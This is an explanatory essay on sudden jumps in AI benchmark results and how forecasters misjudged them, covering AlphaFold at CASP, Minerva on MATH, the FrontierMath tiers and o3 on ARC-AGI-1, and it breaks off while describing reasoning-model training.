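According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best team's median score across all targets rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stagnated. DeepMind's first AlphaFold reached 68.5 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 92.4 in 2020. The hardest targets, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable resemblance to any protein of known shape. After slow progress in the late 2000s and early 2010s, the best median on these was still only about 40 in 2016. AlphaFold raised it to 58.9 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 raised it to 87.0 in 2020.

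We can convert these jumps into years of progress using the average annual gain between 1994 and 2016. Across all targets, the gain was 13 points in 22 years, or 0.6 a year. For the hardest targets, we assume that the best programs of 1994 did no better than chance, which gives the fastest possible rate of later progress. The gain was then 20 points over the same period, or 0.9 a year.

| Targets | Earlier gain per year | First AlphaFold, 2018 | AlphaFold 2, 2020 |
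|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.6 points | 12 years ahead | 38 years ahead |
| Hardest | at most 0.9 points | at least 19 years ahead | at least 29 years ahead |

Both jumps pass AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo reached. The earlier trend is also much better supported than in those cases because it covers twelve contests.

The 2020 figures still depend on ignoring the 2018 results. A new line through the 2016 and 2018 scores gives about 78 on the hardest targets in 2020, and AlphaFold 2 was only about one year ahead of that line. To use it, though, a forecaster would have had to trust a trend based on two scores over one based on two decades of them.

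The 2018 jump also looks smaller when measured by the best prediction from any team for each free-modelling target, as on CASP's website. The average of those scores rose about 13 points, from 52.9 to 65.7, compared with 19 points for the best single team. Part of the first AlphaFold's gain probably came from consistency, since it did well on proteins that different teams had previously been good at.

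Before AlphaFold 2, programs had already improved on a narrower CASP test, which was to predict which distant parts of a chain touch each other in the folded protein. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that the best program's precision rose from 26.7% in 2014 to 74.4% in 2018. This showed that neural networks were extracting much more from the same kind of data. But the best precision was still only 75.1% in 2020, so results on this test did not signal the second jump, which came with AlphaFold 2.

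### What specialists had expected

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who built a competing kind of program, wrote a widely read assessment of the 2018 contest and predicted then that the median score across all targets would reach 70 to 90 by 2022. He recalls in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020) that he privately expected it to pass 90 only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he assumed it had scored about 80. The median passed 90 roughly eight years earlier than he had expected.

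His forecast was reasonable for the other teams. He had predicted a typical error of 4 angstroms by 2022, and he judged this about right for the next-best team in 2020. AlphaFold 2, however, beat all other entrants on 88 of 97 targets. A forecast that describes a field well can still fail if one team finds a better method.

Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate and then president of the Royal Society, said the advance came "decades before many people in the field would have predicted". Some specialists had also thought that learning from data could not be enough. CASP added a category for refining predictions in 2008 because its organisers believed that atomic accuracy would require modelling the physical interactions between atoms. Kryshtafovych and colleagues concluded that the 2020 results suggested this belief was wrong. AlQuraishi admitted that he might also have said that modelling the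 physics was necessary.

AlphaFold 2 finishes with a physics calculation, but this only corrects impossible bond lengths and overlapping atoms and does not raise the GDT score.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

Related proteins in different species usually have similar shapes even when their sequences differ. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one is often accompanied by a mutation in the other that lets them still fit together. Positions that change together across many species are therefore probably close together in the folded protein.

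The first AlphaFold and its rivals reduced this evidence to a statistic for each pair of positions. A neural network used these statistics to predict distances, and a separate procedure searched for a shape that fitted them. The predicted distances could contradict each other, and the network could not learn from errors in the later step.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a program with a different design. It first searches databases for related sequences and aligns them in a table, with one row per sequence and one column per position in the protein. A neural network takes the whole table as input, along with the shapes of a few related proteins if there are any. A second table has an entry for every pair of positions and stores what the network has computed about how the two relate in space.

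The main part of the network, the Evoformer, has 48 blocks of layers that pass information back and forth between the two tables. It relies on attention, a technique in which a network learns which parts of its input should influence which others. The Evoformer uses information about which positions mutate together to update the table of pairs, and uses that table to guide which positions it compares in the sequences.

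The network also updates pairs of positions in groups of three. If positions A and B are 5 angstroms apart and B and C are 6 apart, then A and C can be at most 11 apart. Jumper and colleagues arranged the connections so that the network's information about A–B and B–C feeds into its estimate for A–C, instead of programming this rule in directly.

A structure module then turns the result into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece, starts them all at the same point, and repeatedly moves and rotates them into place. The pieces don't have to stay connected as they move, so the module can correct one region without disturbing the rest.

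The network is trained end to end, so training uses errors in the final atom positions to adjust the weights in every earlier stage, including those that process the sequences. The network also feeds its output back in as input up to three times, which DeepMind calls recycling. It finds the right shape for some proteins within the first few layers, but for ORF8, a difficult coronavirus protein, it rearranged the pieces almost until the end.

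Because experimentally determined structures are scarce, DeepMind also used a first version of the network to predict about 350,000 undetermined structures. Training a new version from scratch on a mixture of the confident predictions and experimental structures considerably improved accuracy.

### Which parts mattered

Jumper and colleagues trained versions of AlphaFold2 with parts removed and found that many different mechanisms contributed. Removing the structure module's attention in three-dimensional space made almost no difference as long as recycling remained. Many specialists had thought this attention was central, and the result was the one that most surprised AlQuraishi (2021) in *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper*. By his reading, removing recycling alone also did little, although Jumper and colleagues credit recycling with a marked gain. Removing both reduced accuracy considerably.

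These results suggest that the two parts do overlapping work, since both refine a rough shape. Removing one part at a time can therefore understate what each contributes. The three-way updates overlap in a similar way, as Jumper and colleagues built them in two forms and either form alone gave accurate structures, though the combination was better.

The sequence databases also overlapped. Removing one large collection lowered accuracy on the 2020 targets by 0.4 GDT points and removing another lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Most proteins' scores barely changed, while a few changed by more than 20 points. Accuracy falls substantially when a protein has fewer than about 30 related sequences, and having more than about 100 adds little. AlphaFold 2 therefore depended on decades of sequencing by biologists, much as AlexNet depended on ImageNet's labelled photographs.

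### Method or scale

AlphaFold 2 trained on 128 cores of Google's neural-network chips for about a week, followed by four days of fine-tuning. DeepMind said this was equivalent to roughly 100 to 200 graphics processors and called it relatively modest compared with other large models of the time. AlQuraishi thought it was a lot by academic standards, but not surprising for this kind of problem. These figures cover one training run, but DeepMind trained five models for its final system and must also have used computing power on designs it rejected.

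New experimental data cannot explain the jump from 2018 to 2020. AlphaFold was trained only on protein structures released by the end of April 2018, although it could look up newer ones when making a prediction. DeepMind also used more computation at the contest than it needed. It ran the network several times on each protein with different selections of related sequences, but later found that skipping this step made predictions eight times faster with about the same accuracy. Without the step, a protein of 384 amino acids took about a minute on one graphics processor.

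After reading DeepMind's method paper, AlQuraishi gave much of the credit to careful software engineering. He had expected to find that DeepMind used computing power to get through problems that others had to solve by being clever, but he concluded almost the opposite. He estimated that academic groups would have needed at least five or six years to match the result. Other groups were improving too, and their automatic programs in 2020 performed about as well as the best entrants of 2018.

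The evidence mainly supports method as the explanation, but it does not fully separate method from scale. The removal tests did not train the 2018 design on the 2020 hardware, which would be the cleanest test, but they do show that changing the design at a similar scale could greatly reduce accuracy.

### What remained unsolved

AlQuraishi agreed with CASP's organisers that the problem was solved for single protein chains, with exceptions. AlphaFold 2 needed related sequences, and it did not predict how several proteins fit together, the different shapes one protein can take, or how a chain folds. He considered most of these remaining problems to be engineering, meaning that specialists now knew a solution was possible. He firmly excluded the folding process from this and was less sure about proteins with several shapes.

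Four years later, his optimism looked partly justified. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports on the 2024 contest. Scores for single proteins had barely moved since 2022, probably because experimental errors now limit how closely predictions can match the measured structures. Predictions for protein complexes had improved enormously in 2022, after entrants adapted AlphaFold's methods to them. By 2024 they scored about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying which parts of the proteins touch, but antibodies bound to their targets remained difficult.

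Other problems remained unsolved. For RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, neural networks were no better than older methods, and both did very poorly without a similar known structure to copy. The reason is probably a shortage of data, since experimenters released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. Of ten targets that each had several distinct shapes, the assessors counted five as partial successes, and only one of those five included an accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape.

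Drug designers need to know how small molecules attach to proteins. AlphaFold 3 (Abramson, 2024) extends the method to many kinds of molecule and relies much less on related sequences. In the 2024 contest, about half of its predictions for small molecules were accurate enough to be useful to chemists, though the targets were relatively easy. Entrants predicted poorly how strongly the molecules bind, even when they had the experimental structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that overall progress seemed "to have stalled", though they expected more data and combinations with physics-based methods to help.

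The next contest ended in Rome in November 2026. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and antibody complexes, according to the Xinhua report by 毛 and 杨 (2026), *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. The team's software runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. These rankings do not show how much closer the predictions came to the experimental structures.

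General-purpose AI systems can now attempt protein structure prediction too. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) found that coding agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures. Without the databases, their accuracy dropped sharply, and they were barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts.

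## Two mathematics benchmarks, MATH and FrontierMath

DeepMind built AlphaGo and AlphaFold for one task each, but language models are more general. They learn to predict the next piece of text from large amounts of writing, and by 2021 they were getting better at most written tests because developers kept making them bigger. Competition mathematics looked like an exception. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters (the learned weights in its network) to solve 40% of their new benchmark. GPT-3, among the largest models at the time, had 175 billion, or about 10¹¹. In June 2022, a model with 62 billion parameters passed 40%.

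### The sum behind 10³⁵

MATH contains 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, 5,000 of them set aside for testing. In one problem, a boy has a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow marbles, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can pick (the answer is seven). A program marks only the final answer, not the reasoning.

For a rough human comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues gave 20 of the problems to university students, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, or 40%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and got the other two wrong because of arithmetic errors.

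The extrapolation matches the scores of four sizes of GPT-2, an older language model. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained each one on extra mathematics exercises and MATH's own practice problems.

| Parameters | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 5.4% |
| 0.3 billion | 6.2% |
| 0.7 billion | 6.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 6.9% |

The largest model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest, which is about 1.18 powers of ten, and it scored 1.5 points higher. Each tenfold increase in size therefore added about 1.28 points. Getting from 6.9% to 40% takes another 33.1 points, or about 26 more tenfold increases:

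parameters for 40% ≈ 1.5 × 10⁹ × 10²⁶ ≈ 10³⁵

The four models' sizes span little more than one power of ten, and the calculation extends their trend by 26 more, so small changes in their scores greatly change the result. If the largest model had solved 50 more of the 5,000 test problems, the same calculation would have given about 10²⁴ parameters.

The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that each tenfold increase in size adds the same number of points. One could equally assume that each fifteenfold increase multiplies the score by 1.28, as it did between the smallest model and the largest. A model would then reach 40% at about 4 × 10¹⁷ parameters, roughly two million times the size of GPT-3. Greater size alone was still not a practical way to reach 40%, but the exponent of 35 deserved little trust.

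The calculation also assumes that only model size changes, but results in the same paper suggested that training data matters too. A GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters that had trained on the extra exercises scored 5.4%, about the same as the 5.2% scored by a GPT-3 model 130 times larger that had not trained on them.

Hendrycks and colleagues also had the largest GPT-2 model write out a full solution before answering, and its score fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one early mistake derailed the rest of the solution, and added that writing out steps might start to help once models made fewer mistakes.

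Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that progress would probably need new algorithms, but they gave no date for them and did not call the benchmark impossible.

### Forecasts for June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the MATH paper, commissioned forecasts of the best score any system would reach on the benchmark by 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for prize money awarded for accuracy. Their median forecast was 12.7% for 2022 and just over 50% for 2025. The 2025 forecast surprised Steinhardt, because most people would score below 50%. At least one person had told his group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

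On 30 June 2022, the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced Minerva, which scored 50.3% on MATH. This was far above the range the forecasters had thought likely, and came about three years earlier than they had predicted. If Google had waited a day, the best published score on the due date would still have been 6.9%, and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic.

The platform's limit on how much uncertainty forecasters could express on some questions does not seem to fully explain their error. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast without that limit. Even for 2026, Samotsvety put the chance of beating 50.3% at only about one in four.

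The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, where they expected 57% and the best model reached about 68%. But they somewhat overestimated progress on a test of recognising images altered to fool the program.

### How Minerva reached 50.3%

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes Minerva. The researchers made it by further training PaLM, an existing Google language model, on 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of mostly technical text. About half came from web pages containing mathematics and half from research papers. The software that cleaned the web pages removed most of the formatting code but kept the formulas, so the model could learn from complete equations.

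Lewkowycz and colleagues put four worked examples in front of each test problem, and the model imitated them by writing out its own steps. It attempted each problem many times, with some randomness in each attempt, and gave the most common final answer, a method called majority voting. If a model reaches the right answer in 30% of its attempts and no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, the right answer wins the vote even though most attempts fail.

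| Parameters | PaLM | With mathematical text | With majority voting as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The table has no column for written-out steps because the models wrote them at every stage. The scores therefore do not measure how much the steps contributed, though voting would help little if a model always gave the same immediate answer.

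The first column suggests that Hendrycks and colleagues were about right about the effect of model size. Their trend line predicts roughly 10% for a model with 540 billion parameters, and PaLM, which is that size, scored 8.8%. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-2 had trained on MATH's practice problems and PaLM had not. Still, a forecaster who knew only that Google would build a model 360 times larger than the biggest GPT-2 would have had no reason to expect a score of 50%.

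Training on mathematical text made the largest difference, adding 24.8 points to the biggest model's score. It also let the smallest model outscore a version of PaLM more than 60 times its size. Forecasters could have seen some sign of this gain in the extra exercises in the 2021 paper. The gains from majority voting and from prompting with worked solutions were harder to foresee, because the key results on both came out after the forecasters made their predictions.

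Some of the progress required no new training. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, a model OpenAI already offered to the public, and it scored 19.1% without voting. That score alone would have beaten the forecast of 12.7%. As with Golle's attack on the cat-and-dog test, the official record was low partly because nobody had published a serious attempt with the available tools.

Majority voting also showed that a model's score could rise with test-time compute, the computation used to answer. Minerva's largest version made 64 attempts at each problem, so each answer took about 64 times as much computation as a single attempt. More attempts would have added little, since 64 already gave 97% of the accuracy that voting could reach.

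The 62-billion-parameter version of Minerva produced the right final answer at least once in 256 attempts on 84.5% of the problems, but voting selected it on only 43.4%. Some of the right answers came from faulty reasoning, but Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated that the share would still be above 68% without them. Someone able to recognise a correct solution could therefore have solved many more problems with Minerva than its benchmark score suggested.

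They also checked whether the model had memorised the test. They took the 100 correctly solved problems on which its repeated answers agreed most, searched the mathematical web pages in its training data for similar text, and found none of the problems there. They then changed the wording or numbers in 20 solved problems, and the model's accuracy did not clearly drop. In a sample of single attempts, about 8% of the correct answers relied on bad reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. So the jump was mostly real, though smaller on hard problems than the scores imply.

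### Forecasts after Minerva

Forecasts of MATH scores improved after Minerva set a new starting point. In July 2022 Steinhardt published a personal forecast for June 2023, based on a list of likely improvements such as larger models and more mathematical training text. The best eligible score that month was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. This was slightly below the middle of Steinhardt's range. It was also within the range given by Hypermind's forecasters, who had missed badly the year before. Soon afterwards GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code, but the forecasting rules excluded this, just as the competitions forbid calculators.

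People who looked further ahead did worse. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 participants, some of them experts in fields such as AI and some of them superforecasters, who have unusually good records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what actually happened:

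| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Minerva came out while the tournament was under way, and many superforecasters seem to have missed it at first. In the opening round they gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50.3%. They later raised their estimates, but not by enough.

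General pessimism about technology does not explain these misses. The same participants expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and they overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Across the 38 questions with known outcomes, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change or continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Both rules would have failed badly on MATH in 2022.

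### FrontierMath and the announcement of o3

By late 2024, the leading models scored so high on MATH that it hardly distinguished between them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, worked with more than 60 mathematicians on FrontierMath, a replacement meant to stay difficult for longer. They wrote original problems and kept them unpublished so that no model could have read the answers. Each answer is a number or another mathematical object that a program can check.

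FrontierMath appeared on 7 November 2024 with about 300 problems in three tiers. Tier 1 is roughly as hard as difficult undergraduate work, Tier 2 suits advanced graduate students, and Tier 3 resembles the exploratory problems of early doctoral research. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao looked at some of the research-level problems and called them extremely difficult. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 量子位, Tao thought the hardest tier might hold AI back for several more years. He had no past scores to extrapolate from, so he had to judge by how hard the problems seemed. The best models at launch solved less than 2% of the problems.

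In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved about 25% of FrontierMath's problems. The record had risen more than tenfold in about a month, but the result did not yet contradict Tao. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and only a quarter were at research level, so a model could in principle have scored 25% without solving any of the hardest ones.

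Epoch AI's own tests gave lower figures. Its highest score for o3 was about 18.7%, according to a later Epoch review. The gap was wider for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that OpenAI reported more than 32% when it prompted the model to use Python, while Epoch got 11% with its own harness. OpenAI also reported that o3-mini solved more than 28% of Tier 3 problems, almost the same rate as overall, but Epoch found that a version of the model did much better on Tier 1 than on the harder tiers.

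According to the post, elicitation may explain at least part of such differences, which is plausible given the size of the gap. But OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to many of its problems and solutions. This caused a dispute after the o3 announcement, because a company that has the answers could train a model on them or choose methods that suit them, even unintentionally.

The best available check comes from a later set of problems, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* explains that OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 at least once in two runs. It solved five of the 20 withheld problems (25%) and three of the 28 that OpenAI had (11%), the opposite of what one would expect if it had learned the answers. Eight problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the check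 did not test o3 directly.

### Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

Epoch added Tier 4 in July 2025 because reasoning models were catching up with the first three tiers. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of its 50 problems, often spending several weeks on a small piece of research and then turning the result into a question with a checkable answer. At launch the best score was about 5%. All models together had solved only three problems, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not properly justified. Epoch warned on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

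| Version of Tier 4 | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, July 2025 | Best at launch | about 5% |
| Original, later in 2025 | GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 13% |
| Corrected, 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 83.0% |
| Corrected, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 90.2% |
| Corrected, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.6% |

GPT-6 Astra also solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that previous systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds the score up to 98%.

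The table mixes two versions of the test. OpenAI had found more mistakes in FrontierMath than expected, so Epoch AI used two AI models to look for suspect problems and had mathematicians check them. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives a higher final count, with errors in 42% of problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43.

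A model can solve a problem correctly and still be marked wrong if the stored answer is wrong. In the worst case, if correct solutions to all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems earned no credit, a perfect solver would have scored 62% on the original version. Some of the rise from 13% to 83% may therefore come from the corrections, but most of it cannot, because even in that case a model that scored 13% out of a possible 62% had solved only about a fifth of the other problems.

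OpenAI's access to part of the answers cannot explain the rise either, because Claude Fable 5 reached 90.2% and its developer, Anthropic, did not fund the benchmark.

Results outside the benchmark support the same conclusion. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes how AI systems, sometimes with heavy human involvement, solved dozens of open mathematics problems in the second half of 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used its internal Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis. This was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and no test file contained a proof to copy.

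Such announcements do not show how often AI fails, though. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tried to measure this with 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. They chose the problems from a list of 652 associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem and no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%, and the four other systems solved none. Scores on FrontierMath's first three tiers and on Tier 4 also started at about 3%, so the low score is a poor guide to how long the new benchmark will last.

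### What forecasters expected for 2025 and 2026

The AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast where several benchmarks would stand at the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's review of the survey, forecasts were more accurate after o3's score was announced. The median was around 30% below the final result before the announcement and around 10% above it afterward.

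The match is less impressive given the errors Epoch found the following year. If a third of the problems were impossible to get right, then 40.7% was about 61% of what a perfect solver could have scored. The review's author had expected clearly more than 50% and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. The author attributes the miss to reading too much into o3 and to treating the tiers as a guide to what models could solve. Faulty problems may also have contributed, in which case the accurate forecasters were partly lucky.

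The group was also unusual. Most respondents who worked in AI had five years of experience or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. As a group, they were much more likely to expect fast progress than the superforecasters of 2022. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as the rest.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
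|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |

A RE-Bench score of 1 is the level of human experts, not 1%. Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew developers were working hard to improve them.

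The largest forecasting error on a benchmark was on Cybench, where models have to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Many respondents who explained their forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores, because evidence that a model was good at cyberattacks would bring unwelcome scrutiny. This second mistake concerned developers' willingness to publish rather than models' abilities, and a forecast of published scores depends on both.

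The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings, which are a form of capability threshold. Respondents gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise from low to medium, and a 65% chance that its rating for models' ability to act autonomously would. Both ratings rose. Respondents gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, which also happened. OpenAI's definition of high risk covered giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, as well as inventing a new threat. Many respondents had argued that a model was unlikely to invent a truly new threat, and they underestimated how soon models could give that help. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, before the question could be settled.

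Forecasts about the wider world were less accurate, with some too low and others too high. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

The following year's forecasts for Tier 4 show that a new trend can break too. In May 2026, shortly before the corrections, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* thought a score of 60% to 70% by the end of the year was most likely, and they put the chance of 90% or more at 4%. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. The market's rules allowed scores on a corrected version of comparable difficulty, so traders had to judge the quality of the questions as well as the progress of the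 models. Until Epoch fixed the test in June, traders who assumed that faulty problems would keep scores down had a sound reason to forecast a low score.

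## ARC-AGI-1 and the arrival of reasoning models

In 2019 François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, created ARC-AGI-1. Whereas Epoch AI tried to keep FrontierMath hard by asking mathematicians for research-level problems, Chollet used puzzles that most people can solve without practice but that computers could not. Language models made almost no progress on them for four years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%.

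*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) introduced the set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes a simple example with 3-by-3 grids that have one grey square in each row. The answer fills each row with a single colour, which depends on whether the grey square was on the left, in the middle or on the right. If left gives red, middle yellow and right green, a grid with its grey squares at right, left and left becomes one green row above two red ones. An answer counts only if every square is correct. A random guess would almost certainly fail, because with ten colours available even this small grid has a billion possible answers.

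Each of the 1,000 puzzles has a different rule, but solving them takes only knowledge that small children have, such as counting and symmetry. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) report that two people who tried the hidden test puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

### Why larger models were not supposed to help

Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it learns new ones. His measure of intelligence averages this ratio over many tasks:

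skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is high when the test differs a lot from anything the system practised on. If a program doubles its skill but needs twice the knowledge and experience, the ratio stays the same, so by this measure the program has become no more intelligent.

Francois Chollet describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs learned from human writing. Given a prompt, the model retrieves and applies the program that fits it best. A larger model stores more programs, but a puzzle with a new rule needs one that is not in the store. In a June 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Francois Chollet*, 2024), he argued that enlarging the store does not make a system more intelligent.

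This argument ruled out only one kind of program. In 2019 Chollet thought that no existing machine learning technique could handle the puzzles, but he sketched a method that might. A computer would write many short programs, keep those that reproduced the example pairs, and run the best of them on the new grid. He expected that a program that matched human scores on the puzzles could learn many other tasks from a few examples. He called this prediction highly speculative, because the puzzles might have shortcuts that required no intelligence.

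### Scores before o3

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. At that rate of 1.25 points a year, language models would have reached 75% in about 2080.

Brute-force program search did better, winning the first contest in 2020 with a score of 20%. It tries combinations of simple grid operations, such as rotating or recolouring, and keeps those that turn each example input into its output. The number of combinations grows quickly with program length. With 100 operations, there are 10,000 two-step programs and 10 billion five-step ones. Still, Chollet and colleagues found that all the 2020 entries combined could solve 49% of the hidden puzzles, so about half of the test could be solved by brute force from the start.

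Progress sped up in 2024, when a new contest, ARC Prize, offered $600,000 to the first team to reach 85%. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle, ran them on the examples, and had the model repair the most promising programs. This raised GPT-4o's score from 5% to 43%.

The team MindsAI used test-time training, which trains a model further on a puzzle's own examples just before it answers. Three examples are too few to learn from, so teams make more by altering them, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. MindsAI's score rose from 33% to 55.5% in about a year.

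| System | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2020 | Direct answer | 0% |
| Contest winner, 2020 | Brute-force program search | 20% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | Direct answer | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | Direct answer | 14% |
| o1-preview, 2024 | Reasoning before answering | 18% |
| Greenblatt, 2024 | GPT-4o writing and testing programs | 43% |
| MindsAI, 2024 | Test-time training | 55.5% |

These scores come from different sets of puzzles, so gaps of a few points mean little. But the table shows that the trend from 0% to 5% covered only OpenAI's GPT models. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also not a reasoning model, scored nearly three times as high as GPT-4o. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, had reached 18% three months before the o3 announcement.

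### o3's scores and costs

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest of the same name, tested a preview version of o3 on 100 unpublished puzzles. OpenAI's servers had already received these puzzles in tests of earlier models, so a leak was possible. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for two settings, with costs estimated from the later price of a related model.

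| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Estimated cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both settings averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using 172 times as much computation raised the score by 11.8 points. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

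OpenAI had trained this version on 75% of the public training puzzles. This was allowed because Chollet had published them for practice and the hidden puzzles follow different rules. But ARC Prize had no version without that training to test, so it could not tell how much the training contributed to the score.

o3's score of 75.7% was about 56 years ahead of the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces GPT-4o as the best ordinary language model of 2024, the lead falls to about 17 years. Contest scores had risen from 20% to 33% in about four years, and o3 was about 12 years ahead of that trend. All three leads exceed the ten-year mark AI Impacts uses. At the contest's pace during 2024, though, o3 was less than a year ahead. ARC Prize also noted that a large combination of contest entries could by then solve 81% of the private test puzzles, so other methods were already close.

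### How reasoning models are trained

A reasoning model starts as an ordinary language model, trained to predict text. Its developers then collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions and coding exercises. The model makes several attempts at each problem, writing out its reasoning and an answer each time. The program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely.

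In a common version of the method, the adjustment depends on how an attempt compares with the others on the same problem:

advantage = reward − average reward

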